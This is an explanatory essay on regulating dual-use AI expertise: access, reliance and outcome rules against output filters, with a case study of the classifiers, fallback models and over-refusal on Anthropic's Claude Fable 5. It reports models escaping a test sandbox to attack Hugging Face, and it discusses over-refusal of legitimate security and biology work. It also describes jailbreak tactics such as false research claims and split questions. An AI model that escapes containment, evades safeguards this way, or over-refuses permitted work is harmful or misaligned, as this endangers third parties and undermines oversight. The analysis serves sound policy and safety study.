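# Regulating users and deployers instead of model outputs for dual-use expertise

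## Where an AI's expert advice can be controlled

Dual-use expertise is specialist knowledge that helps both legitimate work and serious harm. A virologist who knows how antibodies recognize a virus can design a vaccine or make a virus harder to stop. An engineer who can find flaws in a program can fix them or use them to break in. Large AI models now provide such expertise on request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a test in which o3, an OpenAI model since superseded, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols.

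Governments and companies can try to prevent harm from a model's expert advice while keeping its benefits in two ways. An output control limits the model's answers for every user. A user-side rule applies to the people or organizations that use the model and doesn't change its answers. *Structured access* (2022) made this distinction between "software-level" controls, built into the AI system, and "procedural" ones, built into how users access it. For example, a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis can remove medical text from the training data, or can keep the data and refuse customers who want the model for diagnosis.

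The choice is hard because the wording of a question often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. This is a grey-zone request, meaning that its danger depends on who asks and why. A system that receives only the text cannot reliably determine either. Refusing such requests turns away legitimate users such as vaccine researchers, which is called over-refusal, but answering them lets an attacker split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones and combine the answers.

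### From the developer to the act

Suppose someone asks a model where a company's payroll system is weak. The model answers that anyone with an employee's password can redirect that employee's salary to another bank account without further confirmation. Several parties contributed to that answer or will influence its consequences.

*Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), sorts such parties into seven stages: chip makers, cloud computing companies, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. The first few stages are far removed from the payroll question. A government can restrict the sale of advanced chips, but this restricts medical research as much as crime. Curl and Rozenshtein treat it as a general principle that measures are blunter when they apply further upstream.

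The model's developer is the first party that can do much about this knowledge. It can leave texts on the subject out of the training data, try to remove the knowledge afterwards (called unlearning), or train the model to refuse. Removal works poorly for payroll advice, because ordinary bookkeeping manuals also cover passwords, access rights and confirmation steps. Removal is difficult even for plainly dangerous knowledge. Wybitul notes that capabilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many unlearning methods only mask what they are supposed to delete.

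The next point of control is the provider, the company that makes the model available, which is often also the developer. It can run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can also ask customers who they are, keep logs and close accounts. None of this works for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it outside the maker's control. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code (Anderljung and Hazell, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, 2023).

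A deployer is an organization that uses a model in its own work or builds it into a service. Here it might be the software firm that puts an AI assistant inside its payroll product, or the employer whose staff consult the assistant. Either one knows things the provider does not, such as who has logged in and what that person's job is. It can open the assistant to security staff only, or demand a second signature before anyone changes a setting on its advice. (The EU's AI Act divides the roles a little differently. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, "provider" takes in the developer as well, and a firm that builds another company's model into its own AI system can count as a "downstream provider".)

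The user then decides what to do with the answer, and the law already applies to that decision. Hacking is a crime and malpractice is a legal wrong whether or not a chatbot helped. The final stage is the act itself, which requires more than advice. The thief has to get a new account number into the payroll system and money out of a bank. If the employer's system requires a second confirmation for every change of account, the model's answer is of little use. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. Curl and Rozenshtein describe such intermediaries as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs.

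People further down this chain know more about what the advice is for, but each of them controls less. For example, a provider's filter covers all of its customers, while an employer's confirmation step covers only its own payroll.

### Access, reliance and outcome rules

User-side rules differ in when they apply. An access rule applies before the model answers, by determining who may ask for a given kind of help. It usually relies on a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's identity and background, as banks must do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that a provider also needs a policy on which purposes qualify, since a verified name alone does not establish what the person wants the model for. Under an arrangement called trusted access, a provider gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public.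 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described such authorization schemes as hypothetical, but by February 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had announced a pilot.

In practice, an access rule may rely on the same kind of classifier as an output control. In Wybitul's design, the provider classifies the model's output by topic and risk, checks whether the user holds the credential for that topic, and then either releases the answer or invites the user to get verified. An output control would block the answer without checking the user's credentials.

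A reliance rule sets who may act on AI advice in a given role and what checks they must complete first. It applies when someone acts on the advice, and does not restrict what the model outputs or who receives it. For example, a bank may need a human loan officer to sign off on a high-stakes lending decision that an AI system recommends. Similarly, a lawyer must verify citations whether they come from a legal database or a language model.

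An outcome rule sets what an organization must achieve or avoid, whatever tools it uses. In an example from Curl and Rozenshtein, a regulator sets a maximum error rate for medical diagnosis. Duties to protect information are also outcome rules. Some cover personal data, which US rules call personally identifiable information (PII). Others cover controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is US government information that is not secret but must be protected under government rules. An organization that leaks either kind has failed in its duty, whether the leak came from a chatbot or a lost laptop.

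### Misuse and unqualified reliance

Debates about dangerous AI advice often conflate two harms: deliberate damage done with a model's help, and accidental damage done by well-meaning people who follow advice they are not qualified to judge. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and explicitly exclude accidents and incompetent use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include users' tendency to trust confident-sounding answers uncritically. It calls relying on automated systems without enough scrutiny automation bias. In one study it cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Newer models may well do better, but a patient with no medical training still has no good way to identify the bad answers.

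More accurate models reduce the harm from mistaken reliance but increase the harm from misuse, because they give an honest amateur fewer errors and a thief better instructions. The thief also finds out soon enough whether the advice worked, while the amateur may never learn that it was wrong. Requiring a qualified person to check every answer therefore does a good deal to prevent mistaken reliance but nothing to prevent misuse, and if anything would help the thief by catching errors in the instructions.

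Rules for regulated workplaces seldom reach attackers. A hospital or law firm has a license to lose and records that an inspector can demand, but an attacker need not work in such a place. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", so a person who uses a chatbot at home to pursue a private grudge has no deployer's duties. A gang that steals for a living might count as professional on a literal reading, but it can't be expected to keep the required records. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that courts need an identifiable defendant within their jurisdiction, and many malicious users are anonymous or abroad.

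There are two exceptions. Some thieves work in the payroll office, where the employer's logs and double signatures apply to them as they do to everyone else. An outcome rule can also hinder an outsider indirectly by requiring the employer to keep the system hard to rob.

Who should be responsible also depends on the harm. Lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively the "least-cost avoider". Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that this may be the user for deliberate misuse, and the developer or deployer for unpredictable failures such as invented facts. They concede that the answer is often contestable. When a patient follows plausible but false medical advice, the developer, the deployer, the platform that spread it and the patient could each have prevented the harm at some cost.

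### One payroll question, three people

Some criminals make a business of stealing pay through software. Microsoft has described a group it calls Storm-2657, which took over employees' accounts at US organizations, including universities, and diverted their salaries. In the first half of 2025, the group targeted profiles in the personnel software Workday. According to Human Resources Director's *Major HR system hacked again as criminals slip past summer fixes* (2026), the hacking group ShinyHunters broke into Oracle PeopleSoft again in September 2026. Many large employers use PeopleSoft for payroll and personnel records.

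Three people could ask a model the same question, word for word: "Where is this payroll system weak, and how would someone exploit it?" One is a thief, another is a security consultant the employer has hired to test the system, and the third is a payroll clerk with no security training whose manager wants action by Friday after reading the news.

| | Thief | Security consultant | Untrained clerk |
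|---|---|---|---|
| **Output control** | Meets a refusal; can reword the question or try another model | Meets the same refusal and loses the help | Meets the same refusal and has to ask a person |
| **Access rule** | Fails the check, unless he uses someone else's account | Proves her credentials and gets full answers | Gets general advice only, if the check covers qualifications |
| **Reliance rule** | Ignores it | Reviews the findings and answers for them | May read the answer but needs a qualified colleague's approval before changing anything |
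| **Outcome rule** | Runs into better defenses, if the employer has complied | Gets hired, because the employer needs the test | Can do less damage alone; the employer answers for mistakes |

The output control treats all three alike because they typed the same words. The thief has the most reason to keep trying, and he may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks can be simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who got around filters on weapons topics by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. The consultant could truthfully make the same claim, and the model would have no way to distinguish him from the thief. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge, and it admitted when announcing its trusted-access pilot that earlier restrictions had made good-faith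 work harder. A refusal may protect the clerk, who could lock the staff out the day before payday, or leave the system more open than before, by changing access rights based on a half-understood answer.

Access rules help the consultant most. OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access, for instance, gives eligible users fewer refusals for authorized defensive work. The effect on the clerk depends on what the provider verifies. The clerk is a real person with a real employer and would pass an identity check, so only a check on qualifications would hold back advice the clerk cannot judge. Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check below $2 per user and would reserve professional certificates for the riskiest topics. An access rule that checks only identity therefore mainly guards against thieves.

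### Four questions for every rule

The payroll case suggests four questions to ask of any control, whether a company or a legislature wrote it: who it applies to, who can check compliance, how much it burdens legitimate users, and who escapes it.

Whom a rule reaches depends partly on its definitions, as the AI Act's exclusion of private users shows, and partly on which harm it was written to prevent. A rule on relying on AI advice that does not affect a thief has not failed if it was meant to protect a clerk's employer.

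Curl and Rozenshtein ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences deter; they add that certainty of punishment deters far better than severity. The kinds of control differ greatly in how easily compliance can be checked. An outsider can test an output control by typing in the question. Checking an access rule depends on the provider's own records. A reliance rule may leave no evidence except a signature, which doesn't prove that the signer read anything. Failure to meet an outcome rule can become obvious after a break-in, but before one the only evidence may be a self-assessment, an organization's own unchecked statement that it complies.

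The cost to legitimate users allows some arithmetic. Anderljung and Hazell call the problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on the misuses caught ÷ effect on the uses caught)

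If the product is above 1, the control prevents more harm than it destroys value. In an invented example, one payroll question in 10,000 comes from a thief, and a theft does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good, so the Value Ratio is about 0.1. A filter based only on wording blocks thieves and consultants at the same rate. If a refusal also hinders both equally, the Targetedness Ratio is 1, and the filter destroys ten times as much value as the harm it prevents. An identity check that stops 90% of thieves and puts off 5% of consultants has a Targetedness Ratio of 18, which raises the product to 1.8. But if the harm is a million times the value of a legitimate answer, as it might be with a pathogen, the Value Ratio is 100, and even the wording filter prevents 100 times as much harm as the value it destroys. The case for blunt output controls is therefore much stronger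 in biology than in payroll.

The arithmetic holds only if the people a control stops don't find a way around it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how, once banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments over several days or accounts. A thief can split his questions in the same way, or take them to a less careful provider. He can also download an open-weight model and avoid giving a provider his name, though he will still have to get past the employer's second confirmation.

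## Proposals to regulate the use of AI and leave models alone

Some critics of output controls would replace them with legal duties on whoever puts a model to use. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, proposes a five-tier scheme in which the duties depend on the kind of use. It opposes regulating models mainly because anyone can copy a model's files once they are in circulation, so limits on publishing models do little.

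| Kind of use | Examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| General consumer use | Open-ended chat, help with learning | Tell people they are dealing with AI, publish a usage policy, keep users from drifting into riskier tiers, let them report bad answers |
| Low-risk assistance | Drafting, summarizing | Simple disclosure, basic care with data |
| Decision support that affects individuals | Sorting job applicants, prequalifying borrowers | Written risk assessment, human oversight, a record of the model's origin and testing |
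| Safety-critical use | Clinical decisions, running critical infrastructure | Tests for the specific use, monitoring, incident reports, sometimes official authorization |
| Hazardous dual-use functions | Forging a voiceprint to defeat voice authentication | Licensed facilities and verified operators only; a ban on capabilities whose main purpose is unlawful |

The third and fourth tiers consist mostly of reliance rules and outcome rules. The top tier is an access rule, and for some capabilities a ban. A deployer can't enforce these restrictions alone, because a general-purpose model has no separate component for forging voices. The provider would probably have to screen requests for restricted capabilities, much as some companies already do in their verified-user programs for cybersecurity and biology. Even the bottom tier calls for guardrails, which in a chat product means limits on what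 the model will answer.

The title overstates the proposal because, for dual-use expertise, the scheme keeps a restriction on outputs and adds an exemption for people with credentials. The copying objection to regulating models also applies to this scheme, since someone who runs an open-weight model at home can ignore the requirement for a licensed facility.

### An investor's argument

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has campaigned for the same principle. Perault (2025) sets out the firm's case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. US law left the internet's basic protocols alone and held people liable for what they did with them. Someone who attacks another person with a hammer goes to prison, but no special law dictates how to make hammers. Fraud and civil rights violations are illegal with or without AI, so the firm wants governments to focus on enforcing existing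 law, for example by training prosecutors. It argues that rules on development would mostly hurt startups, which, unlike large companies, can't assign dozens of lawyers to compliance.

The hammer comparison works well for a domestic fraudster with assets to seize, less well for a payroll thief abroad, and hardly at all for a pathogen, where punishment comes after the deaths. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a later nine-point plan from a16z, partly addresses such cases by proposing a federal office to test whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, or evade human control. It would also require developers of the more powerful base models to publish a few facts about them, such as their intended uses and the period their training data covers. Both proposals regulate models, though lightly, and the plan doesn't specify what should happen when a model turns out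 to have a dangerous capability.

The investment firm a16z has a financial interest in this debate because it funds technology startups. Rules on development raise costs for the kind of company it funds, while liability for users puts the cost on those companies' customers. The firm responds that its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if a market in unsafe products later collapsed. This is a fair argument that it has an interest in safety generally, but an investor can want a safe market and still prefer that others pay for the damage.

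Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, also each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This network of political committees favors light regulation and a single national rulebook overriding state laws. Donors with a stake in AI fund the other side too. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that supports tighter rules.

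### Why a general-purpose model is a poor target

An academic version of the argument depends much less on compliance costs for startups. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difference between a system built for one job and a model that can do many. A program that screens tenants has a known purpose, so a regulator can work out what might go wrong and test for it. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, legal documents or software, each with its own dangers. These uses mainly share technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and neither is a good guide to harm. Testing the model before release doesn't solve the problem, because later fine-tuning and prompting can change how it behaves.

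Rules that target one technique also encourage people to switch to another. Wang and colleagues cite EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with similar commercial traits. These crops may pose equal or greater risks to food safety and the environment.

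They therefore recommend regulating applications and consequences, but they allow rules on the technology itself as a last resort, under three conditions. Technology-neutral rules must be impractical; the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of intervening must exceed the costs. One candidate is a rule requiring image generators to filter out sexual images of real people made without their consent, which is an output control. Another is a rule to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as the creation of bioweapons, where a remedy after the event may come too late.

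Even in biology, Wang and colleagues would have regulators look beyond the model. A would-be attacker has to turn an idea into a genome sequence, turn the sequence into a live organism, and then grow, test and release it. Regulators would ask which of these steps existing law relies on to stop people, and whether AI makes that step easier. A model that explains the theory probably leaves the main barrier in place if the law works by controlling dangerous materials and laboratories, but it may undermine the law if the law works by keeping methods unpublished. This is a better test of whether to restrict an output than the topic of the question, though it requires knowing how much of the difficulty was ever a lack of knowledge.

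### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Regulating use still leaves open which party should carry the duty. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, the International Center for Law & Economics applied the least-cost avoider principle. It favors a duty of reasonable care that varies with how much control a developer has over its users, with courts ideally working out the details case by case. It also objects that "dual-use" describes almost any tool. That is a good reason not to regulate everything under the label, but a weaker objection to a rule about one named function, such as forging voiceprints.

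These invented numbers illustrate the principle. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same AI model for payroll. Each year, 50 of them carelessly let an untrained clerk apply its advice and lose $200,000 each when the clerk gets the settings wrong. Another 50 lose $200,000 each to thieves who got advice from the same model. Each kind of harm totals $10 million a year. The costs below include inconvenience to honest users.

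| Duty (all figures invented) | Yearly cost | Losses from clerks' mistakes prevented | Losses from theft prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers require a second signature | $1 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| The provider verifies who is asking about payroll security | $2 million | $0 | $6 million |
| The provider refuses all questions about payroll weaknesses | $15 million | $5 million | $6 million |
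| Courts make the person who asked pay for the damage | $1 million | $3 million | $0.2 million |

In the case of the careless employers, the duty belongs with the deployer because the second signature has the largest net gain, $7 million. Suing clerks gains $2 million, and both of the provider's measures cost more than they save.

For the thieves, the provider's identity check has the highest net gain, $4 million. The second signature gains only $1 million, assuming that a thief who has taken over one employee's account can often take over another's. The principle seems to assign liability to the thief, who could prevent the harm at no cost by not stealing, but that liability would change almost nothing if the police catch only one thief in 50. If they recover the full $200,000 from each thief they catch, the expected penalty for a $200,000 theft is $4,000. Curl and Rozenshtein's suggestion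 that the user may be the least-cost avoider of deliberate misuse therefore works only if the law can reach the user.

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* concedes the "intuitive appeal" of holding providers responsible, since users can't redesign a model. Its objection is that providers would respond with overbroad restrictions and make their products much less useful. The third row of the table illustrates this: a blanket refusal costs $15 million and prevents $11 million of harm, even counting both kinds. But the objection has little force against the identity check, which leaves honest customers with their answers. a16z proposes a presumption that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, which a court could set aside if, for example, the developer had designed the product for wrongdoing. One of its aims is to protect developers of open-source models,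 who might otherwise stop releasing them for fear of being sued over strangers' crimes.

If thieves can download an open-weight model of similar ability, the provider's identity check loses most of its value, and the employer becomes the cheapest avoider of a crime it had no part in. The employer also becomes the cheapest avoider if a second signature stops $6 million of theft, because its net benefit would then be $5 million, compared with $4 million for the identity check. The principle gives a clear answer only if courts and legislatures know how well each safeguard works, and they seldom have such figures.

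### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that neither models nor uses should be the main target of regulation for the most advanced AI. Their example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and, after an amendment, cost more than $100 million. That month, OpenAI introduced o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power after training, while it works on a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

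A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. Some risks also don't come from a model's properties. A company might fail to guard a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against use-based rules by citing HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and the like. The bill counted small steps toward a decision as decisions, so an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. (The employer in their example is a small business, which the bill exempted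 as a user, but a larger one would have had the problem.) Ball had already endorsed the general point in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, which says that use-based rules sound market-friendly and often reach much further than rules on models. The Texas bill is good evidence of how badly a use-based rule can be drafted, but weaker evidence against narrow ones. Even so, the third tier of the *IEEE Spectrum* scheme would need a careful definition of decision support to avoid the same result.

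Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, a figure they offer only as an illustration. They compare AI developers with banks, where one bad internal process can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug already on the shelf doesn't usually get riskier because of something its manufacturer does later. The duties could range from regular disclosure of newly discovered capabilities to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants, and they do not choose among them. The proposal therefore doesn't settle how to handle dual-use advice, since a regulator could use such a law to require filters, identity checks, both or neither.

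### Risks that arise before anyone uses the model

Their more fundamental objection is that rules on use come too late for some of the worst risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to tell and may be its victims, so it makes little sense to give them a legal duty to prevent harms such as the model blackmailing them.

Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this argument. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes one incident in which models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity challenges broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were unreleased and had no customers, so an access rule would have had nobody to screen, although the attack drew on the same kind of knowledge that a security consultant might ask for.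 MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law must cover development and testing. A use rule could cover the incident by treating the company that runs a test as a deployer, but it would then in effect regulate developers.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar incidents. They think hard guarantees are practically impossible to get from the technology, and would regulate each use according to how much variation in its answers is acceptable. Their own system for valuing shares gives different results in repeated runs on the same company, with about two-thirds within roughly 7% of the average. They would tolerate more variation in house design than in finance or mental health. This is a sensible approach to unqualified reliance, because people then know how far to trust an answer. It does little about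 misuse, because a thief can run the model several times and keep the answer that works.

Another reply is that developers can't foresee everything either. Fortune (2026) published a proposal for continuous safety management, based on the argument that no one can certify a model against tools that don't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar objection to legislators trying to list future uses. The objection applies to any rule that depends on a complete forecast, and it is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal relies on companies reporting what they find as they go.

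Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach also has gaps. A developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements, and with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be easy to notice. A harder problem is a cheaper model that can help someone make a biological weapon and comes from a company the law does not cover. On regulating AI behind the frontier, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer." Strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are most confident in endorsing heavy investment to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of the most advanced models.

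## Controlling what the model says: the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Critics of output controls say that filters turn away honest users and that attackers get around them. Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, offers a way to check both complaints. Anthropic has described the model's safeguards in some detail and changed them several times since launch. It also offers vetted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, so most differences between the two products come from the safeguards.

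### From refusal training to stored conversations

The first layer of protection is in the model itself: Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests.

Safety classifiers form the second layer. They check answers as well as requests, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers.

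When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a weaker model and tells the user. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, but Opus 5 now handles the biology requests. The fallback makes over-refusal less of a problem, because a security consultant still gets an answer from a capable model. A thief gets that answer too, so the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model. For biology, Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 knows less about the field and can give a malicious user less help.

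Which requests the safeguards block matters most to users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. Looking for flaws in a program is ambiguous, while building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of such flaws) is harmful. At launch the classifiers blocked ambiguous and harmful requests. They also deliberately blocked some requests that were probably benign, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more honest users but lets fewer harmful requests through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

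The last layer works after the conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, and searches it for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. It says it doesn't train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. This layer can catch the thief who splits his question across several requests, while a classifier that checks one exchange at a time will probably miss him.

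Keeping the data is a drawback for customers that handle confidential information, such as banks and hospitals. In September 2026, with the next version of the model, Anthropic announced a system that stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that eligible customers can use the model with no data retention until the system is ready. The classifiers still apply to those customers, but until then Anthropic can't search their past conversations for an attack that took three weeks.

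### How well the safeguards resist jailbreaks

In one of Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic had turned off the fallback to the weaker model, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the test shows only that the classifiers recognize an undisguised attack. An outside partner combined harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them, though each request was a single message. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who could break the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no general way around them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did make progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. Fable 5 therefore holds up well against publicly known jailbreaks, but there is less evidence that it would withstand a skilled attacker with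 plenty of time.

Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, and it distinguishes them by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a user into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory, but not to the harmful behavior the classifiers are meant to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, so the user can work with the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Because of the safety margin, a jailbreak that slightly shifts the line between blocked and allowed requests unlocks only requests that were probably harmless.

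On June 30, Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor, including the one that led to a US export order that had taken the model offline that month. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the government had evidently taken a more serious view. To make such disagreements easier to settle, Anthropic has begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the draft has four criteria.

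| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| **Breadth** | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponization** | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

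The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Capability gain is the criterion most open to dispute, because it depends on what other models can do at the time. A jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe whenever a competitor releases a stronger model without safeguards.

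The scale also affects what a company can truthfully report. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which is a weaker claim than that no jailbreaks exist.

### Why an accurate filter mostly blocks honest users

Attackers are rare among a model's users, which limits how well any filter can work. In an invented example, a model receives a million requests about software security, 10 of them from attackers. The provider can set its filter to one of three levels.

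| Setting (all figures invented) | Attackers' requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety margin | 7 of 10 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 99.3% |
| Moderate margin | 9 of 10 | 10,000 (1%) | 99.9% |
| Wide margin | 10 of 10 | 50,000 (5%) | 99.98% |

At the moderate setting, the filter allows 99% of legitimate requests and blocks 90% of malicious ones. Yet it blocks more than 1,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one. It would block equal numbers of each only if it blocked about one legitimate request in 100,000.

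A provider can still have good reason to accept such a ratio. Widening the margin from moderate to wide stops one more attack and blocks 40,000 more legitimate requests, so it is justified if the attack does over 40,000 times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good. A fallback model lowers that threshold. If its answers are worth four-fifths as much as the stronger model's, each wrongly blocked request loses only a fifth of its value, and the attack needs to be only 8,000 times as harmful. A payroll theft that does 1,000 times as much harm as an answer does good would not justify the wide margin. With the fallback, it would narrowly justify the moderate one, which blocks 4,500 requests for each additional attack stopped, a loss equal to the value of 900 full answers. A pathogen attack that does a million times as much harm as an answer does good would justify the wide margin even without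 a fallback.

This calculation assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter therefore depends on Anthropic later analyzing stored conversations, which can lead it to close an account before the twentieth attempt. Anthropic says its goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

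### Over-refusal since the launch

Anthropic reported in June that the safeguards affected less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure sets an upper limit on how many sessions the safeguards disturb. It includes justified blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so it is not a rate of false alarms. It is also an average over all users, including people who write marketing copy with the model and never make a request that would trigger a classifier.

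Security professionals had a much worse experience. In the first days, SC Media collected complaints from well-known researchers. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said Fable rejected anything loosely connected with security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. These are anecdotes from people who were looking for the limits, but they are consistent with a filter that blocks many harmless requests to avoid missing harmful ones.

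Biology users were affected most, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, explains how the company narrowed the block. The classifier learns from written rules on what is allowed, which Anthropic calls its constitution. Staff rewrote these rules to specify harmless exceptions in detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

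The update mainly benefits patients, students and clinicians, who can now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms or treatment. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gives good reasons why rewording the rules would not easily fix this. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The update corrected mistakes about harmless questions, which is the easier part of the problem, so the vaccine researcher with a grey-zone request has about the same access as she had in June.

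In cybersecurity, blocks fell partly because Anthropic changed its policy. Since Fable 5.1, users can look for software vulnerabilities with the model but can't develop exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) also still go to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. But progress has been uneven. The classifier update that ended the export order in June led to more false alarms in ordinary coding, and Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, because a more capable model calls for a wider margin until the classifiers improve.

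The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Multiplying the successive reductions leaves about 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks and about 9% of those in biology. These figures are rough, because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and against different baselines. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the counts alone can't confirm this, since a filter also blocks less when it misses more attacks.

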